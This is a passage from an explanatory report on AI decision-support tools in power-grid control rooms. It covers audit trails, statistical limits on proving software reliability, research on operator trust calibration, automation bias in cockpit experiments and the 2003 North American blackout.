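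In one scenario, a sound check did not help because the engineer carried out a different plan from the one tested. With ACAT available, the engineer found a set of actions in the study simulator that cleared every violation. The engineer then carried out fewer actions at the console that stood in for the live grid, confident that they would be enough, and violations remained.

In the hardest scenario, the simulator couldn't produce a contingency analysis, so the engineer could check ACAT's advice only against the written procedures. The results were about as good with ACAT as without it, but the engineer lacked the usual independent check when the simulated grid was possibly one failure from a total blackout.

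The trial exposed a confusing label, but with only one participant it can't show how often operators would accept bad advice. ACAT was also an early prototype. The researchers had trouble defining a right answer because there are usually several ways to prevent a violation. They scored how long the engineer took, how much the engineer changed and how far the grid remained outside its limits.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

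A repair that prevents a failure also removes the evidence that the failure was coming. Suppose maintenance software orders crews to replace a part in each of 100 transformers, and none of the 100 fails that year. The software may have found 100 parts that were about to fail, or it may have picked transformers at random. The utility's records would look the same either way, because most transformers get through most years without failing.

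If a transformer fails after crews skipped work on it, the utility learns that the software ranked the job too low. But crews skip the jobs that the software ranked least urgent, so what happens to that equipment shows little about whether the urgent jobs were necessary. Engineers can also examine the parts that crews remove. Wear is some evidence that the software was right, although a worn part might have lasted another ten years.

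A utility could learn more by choosing a few recommended jobs at random, postponing them and watching the equipment closely. That might be reasonable for a small transformer with a spare nearby, but it would be hard to justify for one that supplies a hospital.

Operating decisions can also have hidden outcomes. If an operator redispatches generators in case a line trips, and the line doesn't trip, the operator knows what the precaution cost but not whether the grid would have coped with a trip without it. A simulation can estimate the answer, but it is limited by the same gaps in the model and the data.

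### Reconstructing a decision

Even when an outcome is visible, the utility needs to know what the system did to produce it. The expert who told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's actions was giving an opinion, not a survey result, but there are good technical reasons to take it seriously. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on its data, configuration and policies as well as the model, and that the model may be nondeterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. A utility that keeps only the model therefore can't be sure of reproducing a decision.

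A useful audit trail for a switching recommendation would hold:

- the readings and forecasts as they stood at the time, including any that somebody later corrected
- the versions of the model and the network data, with their settings
- the recommendation and what the operator's screen showed
- what the operator did, and when
- what happened on the grid afterwards.

With these records, an engineer can establish what the system read and did, even if running it again gives a different answer. It is harder to establish why the system did it. The engineer can change one input at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. This shows which inputs affect the recommendation, but it may not yield a reason that anyone could state as a rule.

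New York regulators were auditing utilities' use of AI in September 2026 and saw a risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a utility has solved all these problems, and can see that a system has made n recommendations without an error. Let p be the system's true error rate. If errors occur independently, the chance of a clean run of n is

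(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system with an error rate above this bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Clean recommendations | Upper bound on error rate | Errors this allows per 10,000 |
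|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.01 |

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A system with 2,000 clean recommendations might never make a mistake, but the record alone can't rule out 15 errors in the next 10,000. One error among the 2,000 would raise the bound to about 0.24%.

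Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm an error could do. A few hundred clean cases might justify letting software schedule inspections, but a utility might reasonably want an error rate below one in a million before letting it open breakers. Software that makes 10,000 recommendations a year would need 300 years of clean cases to meet that standard. PJM's dispatch software, which runs every five minutes, would need more than 28 years. Even if none of the 266 restoration events in the Department of Energy's comparison had involved a switching error, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.1%.

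The formula also assumes that someone would notice every error and that neither the conditions nor the software changes. Real records usually fall short on all three. Suppose the system with 2,000 clean recommendations had a major update after the first 1,500, so the current version has a record of only 500. If the utility could observe the outcomes of just 100 of those, the bound for the current version is 3%, twenty times the original figure. After a smaller update, the older results would still be some evidence about the new version, but deciding how much weight to give them takes a judgement about the software, which can't be calculated from the formula.

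Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If only 20 of the 2,000 recommendations came during storms, the bound for storms is about 14%, no matter how good the other 1,980 were. The trials are also not always independent. The grid barely changes between five-minute dispatches on a calm night, so a hundred good solutions in a row may be closer to one independent success than to a hundred.

Aviation and other safety-critical industries ran into this limit decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their work began in response to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

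Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the level of reliability such software needs. They also found that reliability growth models, which use past failures to estimate how reliable a program has become as programmers fix its faults, still require excessive testing.

The other idea is to have separate teams write two programs for the same task, so that one may still work when the other fails. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of the cases that make one fail also make the other fail, both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't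 show that the failures are independent at very high reliability. The same doubt applies to two learned models trained on the same mild winters, since both may fail in the same ice storm.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its targets. A system may well be good enough even if no one can prove it from the system's record. This makes it hard for a utility to decide how much authority to grant the system on the available evidence.

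### What tests, simulations and proofs can add

Simulated tests can be worth more than the same number of ordinary working days because engineers choose the cases. The Texas cold spell of 2021 happened once, but a tester can replay it a thousand times with different power stations failing. A fast simulator might run 3 million cases. The 3/n rule would then bound the system's failure rate only in the simulator, and only for the mix of cases the engineers chose. If the simulator cannot model frozen gas supplies, the 3 million cases provide no evidence about how the system would handle them.

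*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that these techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. It doesn't depend on past successes, but it restricts the design. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* explains that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito's *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* (1991) goes further, favouring techniques that mathematics can describe completely over more powerful algorithms that engineers can assess only by simulation and testing.

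Engineers mostly can't prove that large learned models are correct, and nobody has an exact specification of a good maintenance recommendation to prove them against. But a utility could put a small, simple program between the model and the breakers. This gate could block any command to open a breaker unless a contingency analysis from the past minute shows that the grid would stay within its limits. Engineers could prove that the gate always applies this rule, whatever the model recommends, and the proof would still hold after the model was retrained. The proof would not help if the control room's data showed a breaker in the wrong position, because the gate would then apply its rule to the wrong network.

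## How trust in a system grows and falls with experience

Operators decide whether to use a system based on what they have seen it do, what colleagues say about it, and how well they think they could manage without it. They rarely calculate a bound on its error rate first. Much of the evidence on how they make this decision comes from experiments with a simulated dairy.

### The pasteurisation experiments

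*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) describes two experiments in which people supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and explains how it works in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator sets the heating by hand, and can either type in the pump's flow rates or leave the pump to an automatic controller. The aim is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat, which shuts the plant down.

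In Lee's version, the pump delivered the flow it was set to, delivered 10% too much, or varied at random. Its display was accurate, read 10% too high, or was randomly wrong. Combining these gave nine plants. Each participant ran all nine and rated the pump after every run. In some plants, the pump worked perfectly but its display made it look faulty.

Muir and Moray found that people used automation they trusted and monitored it less, but took over by hand when they distrusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. This can be reasonable, since a harmless fault may be a warning of a harmful one.

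Lee and Moray ran experiments on a similar plant and also asked people how confident they were in controlling it themselves. According to Lee and See, operators tended towards manual control when they were confident in themselves and distrusted the automatic controller, and towards the controller when their self-confidence was low.

Two operators can therefore trust a tool equally and use it differently. A veteran who expects a switching tool to be right 80% of the time, and expects to be right 90% of the time without it, has little reason to follow it. A trainee who trusts the tool just as much but expects to be right only 60% of the time alone has good reason to follow it. During a flood of alarms, the veteran might also start following the tool because they have lost confidence in their own judgment, even though they trust the tool no more than before. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018)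 note in *Understanding Is Key* that participants in the pasteurisation plant similarly turned to unreliable automation during faults they couldn't manage by hand.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid, even though the aid copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

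### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust in a system:

- **Performance** is what the system does. An operator might trust a demand forecast because it has been within 2% all month.
- **Process** is how the system works. The operator might know that the forecast depends mainly on temperature and the day of the week, and that both are ordinary today.
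- **Purpose** is why the designers built the system, and whether people are using it as they intended. A forecast built for a whole region may be a poor guide to one town.

The transformer software started by ranking maintenance jobs and ended up opening breakers. It performed well throughout, so operators who based their trust on performance would have continued to trust it at each step. An operator who considered its purpose would have noticed that nobody had designed it to judge when switching was safe.

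Muir and Moray expected trust to begin with predictability, develop into a belief that the machine was dependable, and end in faith that it would cope with new situations. They found roughly the reverse, and faith was the best predictor of trust early on. The finding became well known, but Jieun Lee could not reproduce it with 12 male students, whose trust was based mostly on dependability throughout. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, called for further replications. Lee and See doubt that there is any fixed order. People often read a description of a system before they see it work, so their trust may have to start with its purpose.

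Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, but Balfe and colleagues watched experienced railway signallers at work in four British control centres for 90 minutes each and compared what they did with their answers to a trust questionnaire. The signallers supervised software that sets routes for trains without showing in advance which route it will choose. They could switch it off for a section of track or set a route before it did. Some intervened much more than others, even when conditions at their workstations were very similar. Understanding the automation was the strongest dimension of trust, whereas laboratory studies had consistently pointed to reliability and competence.

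One likely reason is that safety-critical automation is already reliable, so reliability explains little of why some signallers trust it more than others. Grid control rooms resemble the signalling centres more than the dairy. If understanding matters as much there, operators would find a learned model harder to trust, because they have little to judge it by except its record.

Lee and See also give several ways to judge whether trust is appropriate. The best known is calibration, the match between trust and capability. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time in storms, which come one day in ten. It is right 91.5% of the time overall, so an operator who always trusts it at that level is calibrated on average but far too trusting in every storm. In their terms, this trust lacks temporal specificity, because it doesn't follow changes in capability over time.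 Functional specificity is the same idea applied to a system's separate functions. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability does. If the operator's trust fell only from 92% to 88% in a storm, its resolution would be poor.

### A simple model of trust

A short formula shows how experience could build trust and damage it:

trust = a / (a + b)

Trust in this example is a / (a + b), where a tracks successes and b tracks failures. Both start at 1, so a person with no experience of the system has trust of 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a. In the standard Bayesian version, each failure adds 1 to b, and trust estimates the chance that the system will be right next time. But Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to set the level of trust, so here each failure adds 5 to b. This weight and the starting values are illustrative.

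| Experience | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 successes | 51 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Then one failure | 51 | 6 | 0.89 |
| Then ten more successes | 61 | 6 | 0.91 |

After the failure, it would take 255 successes to bring trust back to 0.98. A tool that makes 40 recommendations a day would reach that number in about a week, but a tool that operators use only in storms might need years. The original 0.98 was also higher than the evidence justified, since 50 results without an error rule out only error rates above about 6%.

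Some measurements fit the standard Bayesian version fairly well. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) had 30 people use three music recommenders that predicted with 80%, 50% or 20% accuracy whether a participant would like a song. Participants rated their trust after every tenth song. The ratings reflected accuracy after the first ten songs and showed no clear change after that. For the 80% system, the Bayesian estimate also changes little, from 0.75 after ten songs to 0.79 after fifty.

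Other measurements show that people learn more slowly than the formula implies. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten trials in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers had also asked how one right or one wrong answer would change that estimate, which let them infer each person's starting values of a and b. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, so someone who should have gone from 60% to 64% would have gone to about 62%. The main analysis pooled right and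 wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether failures deserve a larger weight.

The model also handles time poorly. Lee and Moray found that a fault had its largest effect on trust immediately and a smaller effect later. Lee and See explain that a first-order differential equation can describe this pattern. In its simplest form, such an equation is

rate of change of trust = (P − T) / τ

where T is current trust, P is the level that current performance supports, and τ sets how quickly trust catches up. Under this equation old experience fades. In the a/(a + b) model it never does, and after thousands of successes another failure hardly matters. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation.

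Neither formula accounts for the kind of fault, although this affects how much people trust a system. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant one. This makes sense, because an operator who knows that a meter always reads 10% high can correct for it.

### Errors that nobody sees

An operator who doesn't notice an error counts it as a success. The next table shows how this affects trust in a system that makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong.

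| Errors noticed | Trust if a failure adds 1 | Trust if a failure adds 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the middle row, the 0.90 matches the system's true reliability only because the operator misses most failures but overreacts to the ones they notice, and these two mistakes cancel out. The operator would seem perfectly calibrated, but would become too trusting if failures became any harder to spot.

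Errors may well become harder to spot, because people watch a trusted system less. For example, an operator who still gives failures a weight of 5 might notice half of the 10 errors in the first 100 recommendations, which puts trust at 0.79. Over the next 100, the system makes 20 errors, but the operator now checks less and notices only 2. Trust rises to 0.84 even though the error rate has doubled.

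In some jobs, people don't find out about a system's errors, however carefully they watch. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, with scores for the risk of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction. Participants never learned which assessments were right, and their trust did not become better calibrated as they went along. Listeners in the music experiment, by contrast, could tell at once whether they liked a song. The experiments differed in other ways too, but preventive maintenance is much more like judging skin lesions than judging songs, because if a crew replaces a healthy part and the transformer keeps running, the planner will probably count the job as a success.

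### Early failures and false alarms

In the a/(a + b) model, 50 successes and one failure produce trust of 0.89 in any order. In practice the order matters. If the failure comes first, trust drops from 0.5 to 0.14, and the operator may switch the system off and never see the 50 successes.

Lee and See cite experiments in which automation started out unreliable and then improved, but people trusted and used it less than its later performance justified. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. People who expect automation to be perfect may also stop using it when it makes mistakes. Researchers call this rejection of automation that could have helped "disuse".

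Disuse is harder to reverse when the system acts than when it advises. An operator who ignores a tool's switching advice can still see whether the advice was good, but one who takes over the pump does not see what the automatic controller would have done. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust in Lee and Moray's plant did not fully recover after the automation improved. Returning a distrusted system to advisory mode would at least give a utility's operators a chance to change their minds about it.

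False alarms can make people ignore a system that works well. Suppose fault-detection software monitors 5,000 transformers, 10 of which are developing a fault. It detects 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones, or about 50. The software classifies 99% of the transformers correctly, but a crew that inspects all 59 flagged transformers finds nothing wrong with 50 of them. Even if each false alarm adds only 1 to b, trust in an alert falls to 0.16.

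That figure is well calibrated, since only about 15% of the alerts are real. Yet ignoring the alerts would leave nine failing transformers in service, and 59 inspections may be a cheap way to find them. Whether to act on an alert depends on the costs of inspection and failure, as well as the chance that the alert is right. The software missed only one fault among the more than 4,900 transformers it didn't flag, so the absence of an alert is far more trustworthy than an alert, and a single trust score can't represent both.

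A system's reputation can offset some of the damage from false alarms. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. A control room's shared opinion of a tool may therefore affect how quickly a new operator responds to it, whether or not that opinion is accurate.

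### Trust carried over from one task to another

A good experience with an AI system in one task can raise trust in it for another. Biswas and colleagues gave participants the three tasks in varying order. Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. A person who ended one task at 85% would therefore start the next about 15 points higher than one who ended at 35%, even if the next task was grammar checking, which the AI usually got wrong.

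Biswas and colleagues' rational benchmark, a complete reset of trust between tasks, seems too strict. Participants had no way to know that the AI's accuracies on the tasks were unrelated, and skill at one task is at least weak evidence of skill at another. Still, the trust they carried over was a poor guide to the AI's accuracy in this experiment, and they corrected it slowly.

Trust carried over less between machines in the pasteurisation plant, where Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component but not to an independent component. Whether trust spreads may therefore depend on what people see as a single machine. A control room assistant that summarises alarms, forecasts demand and proposes switching through one chat window looks like a single machine, even if separate models do the work. An operator who has read hundreds of accurate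 alarm summaries might approve its first switching proposal too readily. The participants recruited online were American adults, so the size of the effect among trained operators is unknown.

The same experiment supports the older finding about self-confidence. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or left the answer to the AI. A 10-point increase in their estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of leaving the answer to the AI by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence reduced those odds by about 14%.

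### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it or by recording how often they follow the system. These measures can differ. For example, a planner with no time to read recommendations may accept nearly all of them despite serious doubts about the software. Balfe and colleagues collected both kinds of data from the railway signallers and found that groups who behaved differently also differed in trust, but only on some of its dimensions.

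Questionnaires also have problems. Participants in the skin lesion experiment had difficulty separating how much they trusted a prediction from how trustworthy or accurate they thought it was, so a trust score may be little more than a guess about accuracy. Cheung and colleagues add that asking people often enough to follow changes in trust can interrupt their work.

Recording behaviour avoids the interruptions but leaves the reasons for it unclear. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) write that there is still no definitive, objective way to measure trust calibration. They use reliance as a stand-in for trust and propose measuring miscalibration as the gap between a team's best possible result and its actual result. If an operator and an AI could have got all 100 decisions right but got 88, the gap is 12. The operator might have followed 12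 pieces of bad advice or rejected 12 pieces of good advice. The measure can't distinguish these two problems, which would require opposite remedies from a utility.

### Whether calibration is the right goal

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers rely on trust calibration in situations it doesn't suit. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and an AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but path length was the wrong basis for the choice.

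They argue that calibration requires a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a fixed set of options. These exist in what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people can list the possible situations and their consequences. In large-world problems people can't do this, and must also work out what the goals and options are. Besides deciding whether to trust a recommendation, they could then follow a rule, take a small step first or wait for more information.

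Contingency analysis is close to a small-world problem, because engineers can list the failures and simulate each one. A winter storm is closer to a large-world problem when it freezes gas supplies and knocks out power stations in combinations that nobody simulated. An approval step that offers only "yes" or "no" is poorly suited to such an emergency, because the operator's best option may be to call a neighbouring control room.

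Benk and Sokol consider the objection that calibration just needs a better mathematical theory. They reply that existing theories work only once someone has settled the goals and the options. Their paper presents an argument and reports no experiment, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Large-world emergencies also include many well-defined problems. An operator in an ice storm still has to judge whether the state estimator's output is reliable, and badly calibrated trust could be disastrous. But an operator with perfectly calibrated trust in an optimiser could still approve a plan that relieves an overloaded line by cutting off a hospital, if the optimiser had no data showing that the hospital's backup generator was out of service.

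## How people miss faults and follow wrong advice

Trust matters mainly because it affects how closely people watch a system and whether they follow its advice when other information contradicts it. Psychologists have studied both mostly in simulated cockpits, where they can plant a fault and see who notices. The error rates in these experiments are high, but judging which errors were unreasonable takes some care.

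### Watching a system that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 participants, spread over two experiments, three jobs at once. Participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage an aircraft's fuel, and catch the malfunctions that a program monitoring the gauges missed.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and possibly some of the same data. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred across four gauges. For half of the 24 participants, the program caught the same number in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9. When the program missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on while one pointer moved off-centre. Participants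 had ten seconds to notice before the malfunction cleared by itself.

The two groups started about level. From the second block onwards, people with the variable program caught significantly more of its misses, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. People with the constant program kept catching few. In the last 20 minutes the program stopped working altogether, and the constant group improved but never caught up.

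Parasuraman and colleagues' 1993 paper reports that participants had trouble detecting failures when other tasks competed for their attention. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was, so boredom is an unlikely explanation.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this line of research in 2000, arguing that missing a fault shows complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy requires.

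A participant who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds will miss about two-thirds of ten-second faults. To be sure of finding the two malfunctions that the better program missed, they would need to glance every ten seconds, or 60 times per block. The researchers had also told participants to focus on the other two tasks, and a missed malfunction did no damage, so a glance every 30 seconds might have been sensible.

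This defence doesn't fit all the results, though. Someone who samples at the best rate should look more often when the program misses seven malfunctions per block than when it misses two. Yet within the constant group, people whose program missed seven did no better than those whose program missed two, which surprised the researchers. The variable group caught far more faults with no significant difference in tracking, so their extra glances seem to have done little harm. The constant group therefore probably checked too little, but we can't tell by how much, because the researchers hadn't worked out the best rate.

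### What a check is worth

In a control room, the best rate of checking depends on what errors and checks cost. A check pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes $100 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of errors.

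| Chance of error (p) | Loss (L) | Value of the check | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000 | $400 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | $40 | No |
| 1 in 10 million | $5 billion | $400 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500,000, of which the utility pays $50,000 | $400 to everyone, $40 to the utility | Not to the utility |

An engineer who approves the recommendations in the second row without checking them is using their time well, even though they will occasionally approve an expensive mistake. If a mistake causes a $500,000 loss, the break-even error rate is 1 in 4,000. By the 3/n rule, a utility would need about 12,000 recommendations without an error to show that its system's error rate was lower than that.

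If an error could black out a region, checking pays even when such errors are extremely rare. With a loss of $5 billion, a $125 check breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 40 million, and the utility would need 120 million recommendations without such an error to justify skipping it. A check that catches only a quarter of errors may still be worth making, because at an error rate of 1 in 10 million it prevents an average loss of $125 per recommendation.

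In the last row, customers bear most of the loss, so the utility saves money by skipping a check that society would want. Operators in the control room can face a similar incentive. Checking carefully puts them behind on other work immediately, while most of the loss from an error would fall on someone else. If managers also criticise operators more often for rejecting good advice than for accepting bad advice, an operator who always accepts advice may be responding sensibly to the incentives.

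The value of a check also depends heavily on d. A second program that uses the same faulty data might catch only 5% of errors, which would make it worth $25 in the first row.

The hardest number to know is p. An average of 1 in 10,000 might combine 1 in 100,000 on calm days with 1 in 1,000 in storms, and an operator who used the average would skip the storm checks that are worth $400. The formula also leaves out what operators learn about p by checking. If everyone stops checking because the system is good enough, they may not find out when an update makes it ten times worse.

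### The blackout of 2003

At about 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and the operators' screens did not show that it had failed. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Soon after 16:05, a cascade of failures began that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

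FirstEnergy's operators had other evidence of trouble, as staff at neighbouring grid organisations telephoned to ask about line trips. The operators had received no matching alarms, and it was about 15:42 before one of them told the company's computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the system.

The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the blackout and published its final report in 2004. It found that operators rely heavily on alarms, and that FirstEnergy's operators were in further jeopardy because they didn't know theirs had failed. But none of the four groups of causes it identified is excessive trust in software. They were:

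- FirstEnergy's inadequate understanding of its own system
- its inadequate awareness of how conditions were deteriorating
- its failure to keep trees away from its lines
- the failure of the regional reliability organisations to give effective diagnostic support.

The task force faulted the company for having no procedure to ensure operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working. Computer staff had restarted a server that afternoon without checking with the control room that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator, MISO, also lacked an effective state estimator for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst who had fixed a data problem forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. These were failures of organisation and memory that could have happened even to people who distrusted their software.

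The operators made an omission error, but it is harder to say whether they were complacent. To apply Moray and Inagaki's standard, we would need to compare how often they checked the underlying readings with how often they should have. Operators with working alarms can reasonably check less often, and these operators thought their alarms were working.

The lack of alarms could have meant that no lines had tripped or that the alarm system had stopped working. Checking would have taken little effort compared with the loss. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the cascade could have averted the wider blackout, but operators who think the grid is healthy have no reason to do that.

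### Acting on a wrong instruction

An operator can miss a silent failure by looking elsewhere. Following an instruction that an instrument in front of them contradicts seems harder to excuse. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how often people do this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and Skitka's NASA report appears to describe the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, tracking a target while they responded to gauges and points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right.

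| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students followed wrong instructions 65% of the time, but Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as their accuracy on the six silent events, which makes the figure easy to misreport. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the published error rates as 41%, 3% and 65%, which agree with the averages in the table.

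Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. By this measure, they trusted the aid too little, even though they followed it too often. Students who felt that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

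Students with and without the aid faced the same six events, so their omission errors can be compared fairly. The experiment has no comparison group for commission errors, because students without the aid had no bad instructions to follow. The 65% therefore doesn't show how much more often people obey a computer than they would obey, say, a co-pilot.

Professional pilots made similar errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today's account of what appears to be the same study, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could reveal a fire.

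The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose an engine fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers weaken the defense that a fire is urgent enough to justify acting on a warning that is probably right. They knew the right policy and didn't follow it, which suggests that asking operators how they would treat a recommendation is a poor way to predict what they will do.

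The design of a checklist can have a similar effect. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992, *Electronic Checklists*) gave crews a simulated engine problem and either a paper or an electronic checklist. According to Skitka, the crews had to decide which of two engines was more damaged. Aviation Today gives figures that seem to come from this study: 25% of crews with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of those whose checklist automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

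Mosier and colleagues concluded that people gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on the system state it displays instead of checking the system itself. They thought that carrying out the steps from memory had the same effect. So part of the problem may be that the procedure becomes too automatic, whether a computer or a well-practised crew carries it out.

### Looking without noticing

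Some people who follow wrong advice may look at the other instruments without taking in what they see. Skitka used written scenarios to test the two simpler explanations: people don't look, or they look and discount the reading.

In one study, 70 students imagined they were flying a plane and had just heard a loud bang. The computer advised them to turn off engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was and varied those figures across 18 choices. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01, which indicates almost no overall preference. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. A similar study about a car, with 69 students, produced an average of −0.01.

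Skitka took this as evidence that commission errors happen because people fail to check, since students who had the contradiction in front of them showed no general preference for the computer. That seems reasonable, but the scenarios removed most of what makes a cockpit difficult. The students had no target to track, and the researchers made sure they had understood what each source recommended. The study therefore can't rule out that busy people look at a gauge without noticing that it contradicts the computer. The averages also hid that some people in the plane study leaned consistently towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

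*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in both kinds of error. When a system has worked well for a long time, people attend less to the raw instruments, especially if they have other things to do. Each uneventful day then seems to confirm that the instruments didn't need watching. If the system doesn't signal a fault, people miss it. If the system gives a wrong instruction, they follow it because they have given too little attention to the reading that contradicts it.

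This account explains why the students in Skitka's experiment could doubt the aid and still obey it, since doubt doesn't help someone who isn't looking at the gauge. The account also fits the findings that experts make these errors and that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, because knowing how to read a gauge is little help when your attention is on something else.

Inattention is probably only part of the explanation. Aviation Today raises the possibility that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely will doubt themselves, and assume that they have fallen behind rather than that the computer is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators may have faced a similar choice when a neighbour reported a trip that had set off no alarm. They had heard the report, so they had to decide whether to believe it or their alarm system.

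Electronic displays make contradictions harder to notice. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, points out that experienced pilots can look out of the window and recognise that an approach looks right. With instruments, they have to work out whether the readings agree with one another and with the aircraft's mode.

Mosier gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, and the setting read "−33". But the aircraft was in a mode in which "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and it hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. A pilot who checked only the number would have seen the expected digits, so the pilots had to check the mode as well to catch the error.

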